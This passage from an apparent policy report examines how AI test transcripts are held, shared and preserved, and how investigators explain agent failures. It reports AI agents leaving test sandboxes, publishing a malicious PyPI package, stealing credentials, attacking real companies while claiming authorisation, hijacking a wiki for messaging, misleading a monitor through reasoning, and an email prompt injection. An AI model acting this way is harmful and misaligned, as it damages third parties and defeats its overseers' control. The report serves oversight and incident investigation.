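Anyone can request the unpublished texts under both countries' freedom of information laws, though officials can withhold material such as trade secrets.

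### Where the missing terms might be

AISI and the developers may have discussed who keeps what, even if the table doesn't show it. Ministers and chief executives sign memoranda like these to announce partnerships. Most of the text is about growth, skills and public services, so it is unlikely to specify details such as how long tool-call logs are kept.

There are also signs of other agreements. Anthropic has given AISI classifier prototypes and internal documents on known weaknesses in its safeguards. A company would be unlikely to share these without some promise of confidentiality, but the Anthropic memorandum contains none. The Australian Government (2026) was more open about other agreements in its own memorandum with Anthropic, which expressly allows the parties to make "separate arrangements" for particular areas of work. That memorandum has no legal effect and no terms on test data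 either.

An access agreement for a pre-deployment test could plausibly cover who may see the model's outputs, what the institute may publish and when, and whether it must delete anything afterwards. The developer might also make promises, such as not to train on the institute's private test questions. It is harder to guess whether any existing agreement covers incidents during a test. A lawyer drafting one in 2024 would have worried mainly about leaks, and perhaps not about the model attacking third parties.

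After the July 2026 test, AISI and Anthropic had to agree terms before their researchers could study the unredacted transcripts. This suggests that any earlier agreement between them did not fully cover that case. If a contract had given Anthropic a right to the logs, they would have had less to settle. But they may have needed new terms for a narrower reason, such as the personal data of the people the model had contacted.

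Where no agreement covers a record, control falls to whoever possesses it, and the other side can only ask.

There is a case for keeping the terms loose. In its release, NIST presents flexibility as a virtue because AI changes quickly and the agreements have to keep up. A developer may also share more if it isn't committing to do so permanently. AISI received raw reasoning from Anthropic and later from OpenAI, although neither company's memorandum mentions it. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, and it might have had fewer to test if it had insisted on a detailed contract first. But loose terms also make it easy for a developer to stop sharing.

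### Mythos 5.1 and what "voluntary" means

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Outsiders did test the model, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) cites work by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, on whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research.

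Anthropic did not explain why it had left AISI out. In its launch announcement, the company said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners, as quickly as possible. The limited release doesn't settle why AISI was excluded, because an institute can test a model that nobody in its country is allowed to use. eWeek pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and AISI still tested it.

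The timing looked bad because AISI had published its report on the July test four weeks earlier, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in that test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked its decision to those findings. Nothing that has come out since suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, and later reports point to Washington instead.

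On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

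The request also affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI reportedly would not get to test them either.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House caused the Mythos 5.1 decision. Politico was more careful, reporting that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Butcher dated the White House's order to September, but Anthropic released the model on September 1, so either the order came earlier or the company anticipated it.

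OpenAI's flagship model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, also complicates the official's account. The Cabinet Office confirmed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that AISI tested Astra before its release in early September. If the policy covered every frontier model, the US must have either finished its own review of Astra before AISI started testing or let OpenAI go ahead without one. White House pressure is still the best available explanation for Anthropic reportedly withholding Mythos 5.1, but the company has not confirmed this explanation.

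The British government responded mildly in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and that the risks of AI cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. Privately, officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give AISI early access, according to Reuters' account of the story, which The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

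AISI did eventually test Mythos 5.1, and a test after release can produce the same logs as one before it. But the findings come too late to change the safeguards the model launched with.

The wording of the memoranda was a poor guide to what the companies would do. Anthropic had stated that it "will continue" its research collaboration with AISI, while OpenAI had only listed things that its partnership "may include". Yet in the first week of September, OpenAI gave AISI its new flagship model before release and Anthropic didn't. Neither company broke its memorandum, because neither document promises pre-deployment access. Google DeepMind's memorandum does promise access, but it isn't legally binding.

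None of the four memoranda covers what happens when another government objects, which is what happened. The US can put pressure on these companies in ways the UK can't. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that temporarily cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That month President Trump also signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order ruled out a licensing regime, but the White House soon asked OpenAI to stagger a release, before the voluntary process existed. In August the administration met technology leaders to finalise a review for "closed" models, which their developers control tightly, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It was unclear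 at the time whether the White House would publish the details.

If a request from the US government conflicts with a developer's non-binding memorandum with the UK government, the developer will probably follow the US request. AISI cannot run tests or produce transcripts without access to a model, so its supply of records depends on American policy as well as on the developers' goodwill.

An institute in this position also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, because a developer embarrassed by a report could withhold its next model. AISI published its July findings anyway. It lost access a month later, apparently for another reason, but a voluntary system does not protect a tester if a company decides to punish it.

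The developers also depend on the institute. In early September, while AISI was waiting for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had still not finished reviewing AISI's transcripts from the July test. Anthropic published the results on 23 October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day AISI published its own investigation and eleven weeks after AISI's first report. The memorandum between the UK and Anthropic did not oblige AISI to share those transcripts or Anthropic to share the model.

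## Which laws restrict or require the sharing of test records?

The main AI safety laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but none requires a government institute to give a developer the transcript of a failed test. Several older laws limit what an institute may disclose. They mostly protect the developer's secrets from others, so they rarely stop an institute from giving a developer the log of its own model. Classification, data protection and criminal inquiries are more serious obstacles to sharing. In June 2026 the US also used export law to cut off all foreign access to two models.

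### Trade secrets and freedom of information

A log from a pre-deployment test can reveal a lot about an unreleased product, such as which systems it can hack and how its safeguards fail. Freedom of information law in the UK and the US lets anyone, including competitors and journalists, request such a log if the government holds it.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI, which is part of central government and normally has 20 working days to answer a request. AISI can withhold information if national security requires it and the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Information that came from or relates to GCHQ or the other intelligence agencies is exempt even if the public interest favours disclosure. If AISI designed a cyber test with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the records would probably fall under that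 second exemption.

The Act also protects information that a body obtained from someone else in confidence, if that person could sue over its release. This exemption fits the internal documents on classifiers that Anthropic gave AISI. A transcript is a harder case, because the model's replies came from the developer's servers but AISI's sandbox produced the results of each command. For those results, AISI would probably have to rely on the exemption for commercial interests, which again requires it to weigh the public interest.

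American law has a similar gap. Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Exemption 4 lets them withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", according to the text of the Act reprinted in *Statutory Appendix*, a US Supreme Court filing. A company counts as a person, but a federal agency doesn't. CAISI could therefore withhold a developer's documents more easily than a log from its own test harness. However, courts have let agencies withhold their own documents that would reveal what a company had supplied.

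A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would close the gap. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can withhold its own results for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had its partner supplied them. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced such an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with confidential data.

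CAISI's agreements with developers don't appear to be CRADAs. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda. NIST didn't state the legal form of the newer ones, though it had called the OpenMined agreement a CRADA less than six weeks earlier. On the public evidence, CAISI's test logs are covered only by the ordinary exemptions.

The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for US federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. They face up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. A CAISI employee who sent OpenAI's test transcripts to Google, or to a foreign institute without OpenAI's consent, might break this law. Sending them to OpenAI would be much safer because the secrets in them are its own.

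Freedom of information exemptions allow a government to refuse a request, but they don't forbid it to share the record voluntarily. If an institute cites commercial confidence when it refuses to give a developer the log of the developer's own model, it is therefore choosing to withhold the log, unless the log also contains someone else's secrets.

### What governments have to keep

Both countries also regulate how public bodies keep and destroy records. The UK's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to safeguard their records, whatever the medium, and to select those worth keeping permanently. Selected records normally go to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old, and departments can destroy the rest. The Act sets no minimum retention period for records such as tool-call logs. But once someone has requested information they are entitled to, an official who destroys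 it to prevent its release commits an offence under the Freedom of Information Act.

American rules on destruction are stricter. Federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the Archivist of the United States has approved. CAISI could agree to a developer's request to delete its transcripts a month after a test only if a schedule allowed it.

Neither country's law would have preserved most of the evidence that disappears when a test ends. These laws cover records that an agency has made or received, and they don't require testers to save a snapshot of a machine's memory or record network traffic. Officials could plausibly treat the sandbox itself as temporary working material.

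### Classified tests

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to the transcripts or even a summary.

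The order's voluntary framework for sharing such models before release includes conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions presumably determine which officials may keep a transcript and who else may read it.

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The threshold for covered models is also secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, so they probably know more about the rules for test records than the public or most allied governments do.

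If a model misbehaved in a classified test, the developer could have the weights and the raw reasoning but be unable to learn what task the model was attempting. Officials could prepare an unclassified extract, but an investigator would have to trust their choice of what to leave out. The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 creates a similar problem by making it an offence for officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures about defence or certain other protected subjects. Releasing a transcript that shows how to break into a military system might be such a disclosure.

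### The June 2026 export order

Export controls affect another part of the evidence, the model itself. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government ordered it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

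Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) links the order to press reports that a US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would exclude AISI. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

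The order's legal basis was disputed. Sending someone a model's weights looks like an export, but API users never receive the weights. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

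The department would probably counter that foreign users could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because export rules already exempt compiled software in a similar situation, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so the question probably remains open.

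The order's definition of foreign nationals included organisations not incorporated in the United States, as well as people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence before AISI could use Mythos 5. For two weeks in June, even Anthropic's own researchers could not have used the model if they were foreign nationals. AISI ran its cyber test with the model from 25 to 28 July, less than four weeks after the order ended. If a similar order had come during the investigation, AISI would have kept its transcripts but lost the ability to rerun the model.

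Export controls might also apply to the transcripts themselves. According to the Harvard essay, Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual output might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. An American company might then need a licence to send abroad a transcript containing a working cyber weapon. The June letter named the models but not their outputs.

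Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy volatile. Washington supported that description when it later asked developers to keep new models from AISI and soon reversed the request. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, called any UK strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". His view looks too gloomy after the reversal, but an institute that expects to investigate a failure months later can't assume it will still have the model.

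### Outsiders' data and criminal inquiries

Data protection law applies when a run involves real people, such as the software maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent approached in AISI's July test. UK law allows AISI to share the transcript of such a run if it has a lawful reason and limits the data to what the purpose requires. AISI must meet further conditions to send the transcript to a company in the United States. Replacing names with codes makes sharing easier but can remove evidence. For example, an investigator who is assessing whether the model had good reason to believe that a maintainer was a real person may need to see the profile page the model saw.

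A criminal inquiry could restrict sharing further. The June executive order told the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The people who ran the model and the people who supplied it might fear prosecution, and their lawyers might then advise each side to tell the other as little as possible.

An inquiry would at least protect records from deletion. Under US law, someone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison. In Britain, destroying evidence can amount to perverting the course of justice. Police can also obtain a court order for a log that an institute or developer doesn't want to hand over, but whichever of the two lacks the log would not necessarily get to see it. Prosecutors may prefer to keep a transcript private until trial, even while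 the model is still in use and its developer is trying to find the fault.

### The EU's reporting duty and investigative powers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it with fines until 2 August 2026.

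The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which according to DLA Piper (2025) include death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. AISI found no real-world harm from its July test, so the attempted attack on the software project probably did not qualify on a strict reading.

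The Act may not cover tests done before release. Article 2 excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion seems to cover tests on a simulated network, but it is unclear whether it still applies after an agent has left the simulation and attacked a real company.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets more precise deadlines. A developer has two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

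Developers have already reported events much less serious than a death. OpenAI filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly. A Commission spokesperson said that reports had to be "quite precise and accurate" about planned remedies, a standard that a developer would struggle to meet without the transcript.

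Article 91 also lets the Commission require a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, through the API or with deeper access, including to source code. A developer that refuses access, or answers a formal request with misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

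The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 apply to developers. It can use them to make Anthropic hand over its API request records, but not to demand AISI's transcripts or a copy of AISI's test machines. The Commission could run its own evaluation. The new logs might show whether the model tends to misbehave, but they couldn't show what happened on AISI's machines in July.

Article 78 restricts what the Commission may do with the evidence. Officials have to protect trade secrets, request only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable confidentiality arrangements. AISI tests models but doesn't regulate anyone, so it probably couldn't receive information under this rule.

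### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

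The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

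Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". If an institute tests whether a model will deceive its overseers and the model does, the deception isn't a reportable incident. A hacking challenge is different because its purpose is to measure skill. But the rule concerns deception of the developer, and an agent that tricks a state institute's monitoring system hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. The July attack therefore probably falls outside the California definition too.

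SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to any of a company's frontier models, including those that aren't on sale. A launch also requires a transparency report, but giving an outsider a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can therefore supply AISI with a pre-release version without first publishing the report.

California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests. State officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year. Foreign institutes aren't on the list of recipients, so AISI might never learn that a model it was testing had caused an incident elsewhere.

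New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk. Much of its reporting section matches California's word for word, but New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts that period when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to hold a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace such state rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so either statute could be overridden.

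OpenAI has asked Congress to set a lower threshold by requiring written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such a rule could cover incidents like the July test even if nobody was hurt. The drafting would determine whether it covered AISI's controls as well as the developer's own.

### Britain's voluntary system

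The UK has no AI law that requires developers to submit models for testing or to report incidents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

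As of 6 August, the UK government had not committed to replacing the voluntary system, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). eWeek noted that any law would have to specify whether it covered only a base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. That choice would also determine which records the tests produce, because a law limited to base models could be satisfied by question-and-answer tests, which leave no machine state to preserve.

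A testing law could require a company to submit its model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't override an American export order. It also wouldn't settle who keeps the transcripts unless Parliament added a rule on that. The obvious addition would be to require both sides to preserve their records after an incident, which would be a small burden and wouldn't force either to reveal anything immediately.

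### A 15-day deadline and no transcript

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a British institute tests a model that is already on sale in the EU. The agent leaves the test network, reaches a German hospital's computers and shuts down a system, and a patient is injured. On 4 March the institute works out what happened. At 9 a.m. on 8 March it phones the American developer, names the model and describes the injury. But the institute can't send the transcript until 12 April because the transcript contains patients' data.

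The table shows when the developer would have to report if the event met each law's definition. The developer might dispute that it does, for example by arguing that nobody lost control of the model, since the institute could have stopped the run at any time.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 23 March |
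| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that it happened, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 11 March, 9 a.m. |
| Both states, if there is still an imminent danger to life or health | The developer discovers the danger | 24 hours | 9 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not defined | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health | 10, 13 or 23 March |
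| UK AI law | No duty to report | None | None |

The institute's knowledge on 4 March does not start any of these reporting deadlines, because the duties depend on what the developer knows. If the institute had waited until May to call, the developer could have reported on time in June. The Next Web made a related point about the January incident that Anthropic found only in August, noting that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident and that finding out can be expensive.

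California's word "discovering" is also ambiguous. A cautious developer would count from the telephone call, but another might claim that the call was only an allegation and that it discovered the incident when it read the transcript on 12 April, which would move its deadline to 27 April. That interpretation would reward a company for not asking questions. New York's "reasonable belief" test mostly prevents this, since a government institute's detailed account of an injury would be enough for most people to believe it.

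The developer could file a truthful report without the transcript. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer could attribute the first three to the institute and answer no to the question about internal use. It should add that it has not seen the log. Both states allow amended reports, so the developer could correct its report in April.

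A developer without the transcript could not truthfully explain why the model attacked the hospital, or state that its safeguards had worked. Saying "we have found no evidence that the model knew the hospital was real" would be literally accurate but misleading if the developer had no transcript to examine. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would have trouble relying on that exception if it did not disclose that it lacked the main evidence.

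The EU report would be harder to complete. Under the code of practice, the report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but only to the best of the developer's knowledge. In March the developer could give the institute's version of events and list what it was still trying to obtain. Its first four-weekly update would be due in early or mid-April, possibly before the transcript arrived.

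Meanwhile, the developer should check its own API records. Under a 30-day retention period, it would delete the requests from 1 March at the end of that month unless it put a hold on them. None of the reporting deadlines in the table would require that hold. If the developer filed all its reports on time but forgot the hold, it could lose the raw reasoning almost two weeks before the institute's transcript arrived.

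## What does an investigator need to explain a model's failure?

An investigator has to find out what the model did, what it affected, why it acted as it did, and whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Each question requires different records, and different organisations usually hold them. An investigator with a complete tool-call log, for example, can establish what the model did and still not know why.

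*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records each kind of explanation requires. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace causes from the final error back to the organisation behind it. For an AI agent, the paper looks for causes in how the developer built and trained the system, in the circumstances of the task, and in the agent's own errors. An agent may overlook evidence, misread it, choose badly, or make a sound choice and carry it out incorrectly.

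Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. From public information, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The data leaks either way, but the two faults probably need different repairs. An investigator would need the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

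| Question | Records that answer it | Who usually holds them in a state test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Transcript, tool-call log, harness configuration | Institute |
| What did it affect? | Machine state, network traffic, logs of any outside systems it reached | Institute, and the owners of those systems |
| Why did it do so? | Raw reasoning, the same model version, weights, training records | Developer |
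| Did it happen elsewhere? | Transcripts of other tests, and a list of every place they are stored | Each party, for its own tests |

### Preserving the evidence

People who investigate computer break-ins collect the most short-lived evidence first, a rule they call the order of volatility. On a test machine, that means memory, running processes and open network connections, then temporary files, then the disk. An operator can stop a misbehaving agent and keep the memory available for copying by cutting the network connection and pausing the virtual machine. Shutting the machine down, the obvious response, would also stop the agent but would erase the memory.

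In a government test, the investigator also needs records from outside the sandbox. Inspect's recovery databases last a few days, the developer's request records last perhaps a month, and the model snapshot is available until the developer withdraws it. As soon as the institute suspects a problem, it should therefore ask the developer to keep the request records, even if nobody knows yet whether they will matter.

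The investigator must also be able to show that nobody has changed the evidence since the test. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. An institute could hash its log when a run ends and send the developer only the hash. If the developer later received the log, it could hash the file and check that the two hashes match.

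A match would show that the log hadn't changed since the institute hashed it, but not that the log was complete or accurate. Any output that Inspect had cut before then would still be missing. Redaction also breaks the match, because removing even one name changes the hash. The institute can reduce this problem by hashing each message separately, so that the developer can still check the unredacted messages.

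Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether anyone altered it. For a transcript, it would list who exported the log, who received each copy, what they removed and the hash of each version. AI investigations especially need this because researchers often restart a model from a transcript they have deliberately edited. The edited copy has the same format as the original, so if someone mislabels it, a colleague could quote as evidence text that the model never saw in the original run.

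### What the model affected

A transcript shows what an agent sent to another computer and what came back. Anthropic's inquiry into its own cyber tests shows how much such a record can explain to an investigator who has nearly everything else.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers a review of 141,006 runs. The incidents involved six of those runs, all in environments from the contractor Irregular.

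In the most elaborate case, Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked login details that the model used to get into that company's database.

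In four other runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the last incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic thinks all fifteen systems that installed the package belonged to security firms, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. The transcript can support that only indirectly. The firms' own logs would show what the code did on their machines, but the firms are not required to share them.

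Anthropic's second report, published on 9 September, needed two corrections a day later. Anthropic had written that PyPI removed the package after about 90 minutes, but it took less than an hour. It had also written that the research model penetrated several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and got into one. Both mistakes were about the effects of the model's actions, and Anthropic had the full transcripts throughout.

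Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record the state of each tool before, during and after an agent uses it. A tester can record this in its own sandbox, but not on a server that someone else runs.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models assumed real systems were part of the exercise because their prompts had ruled out internet access, and it called that assumption "arguably" reasonable. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was a real company.

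By September, Anthropic had withdrawn most of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was the models' own statements. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

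The July and September reports drew on the same transcripts. The July report came out a week after the review began, but Anthropic had time to run experiments for the September report. It could run them because it held the raw reasoning, the exact model versions, the weights and the training records.

### Reading the reasoning

The simplest method is to read what the model wrote before each action. In the PyPI run, which lasted about 1,880 actions, Mythos 5 wrote at action 81 that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not acceptable. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

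To check whether that conclusion was reasonable, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the results as probably real, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly done so about 1% of the time. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

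This comparison requires the raw reasoning and the complete tool results, because a summary could easily leave out a doubt that lasted for one action out of 1,880.

A model's written reasoning leaves out some of what influences the model, and it can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors, itself a language model, on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The rate was this low because Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated. After Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

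The research model's transcript had the opposite problem. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. An investigator should read the actions alone first, then reread the whole transcript, including the reasoning.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also question the model about what it was doing. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, add a message from a human, and sample the model's answer many times. This requires the full transcript up to that point and access to the same model version.

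Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points in the run whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had, if anything, grown. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, against 13%).

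By contrast, 89% of Opus 4.7's answers described its target as a real company, and 75% included a claim that it was authorised to access the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, every reply acknowledged that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

That last result warrants some caution because the second question strongly hints at the right answer. Anthropic found that wording generally mattered a good deal. For example, "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

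A model's answers can also contradict each other. When Mythos 5 gave an answer that allowed for some chance of causing harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model's reply reversed that answer and described the environment as certainly simulated. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases.

### Restarting the run with different evidence

Researchers can use resampling to investigate what caused a harmful action without relying on the model's own account. They copy the transcript up to just before the action, restart the model from there many times, and count how often it takes the action again. They then change one thing in the copy, such as a line in a tool result, and repeat the count. If the rate changes, the edit probably caused the change.

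Anthropic did this with the Opus 4.7 transcript. The table shows how often the restarted model engaged with the real company's system. Sometimes the model only read public pages or data, but other times it changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past its login.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Restarts in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
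| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A banner in the system's output stating that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which fits with Opus 4.7 having already described it as real, but evidence that the model lacked permission to attack it made a large difference. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the model had understood what it was attacking but not whether it was allowed to.

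The result with Mythos 5 was more worrying. At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that misreading the evidence was not the only cause of the attacks, because a better reading should have reduced them.

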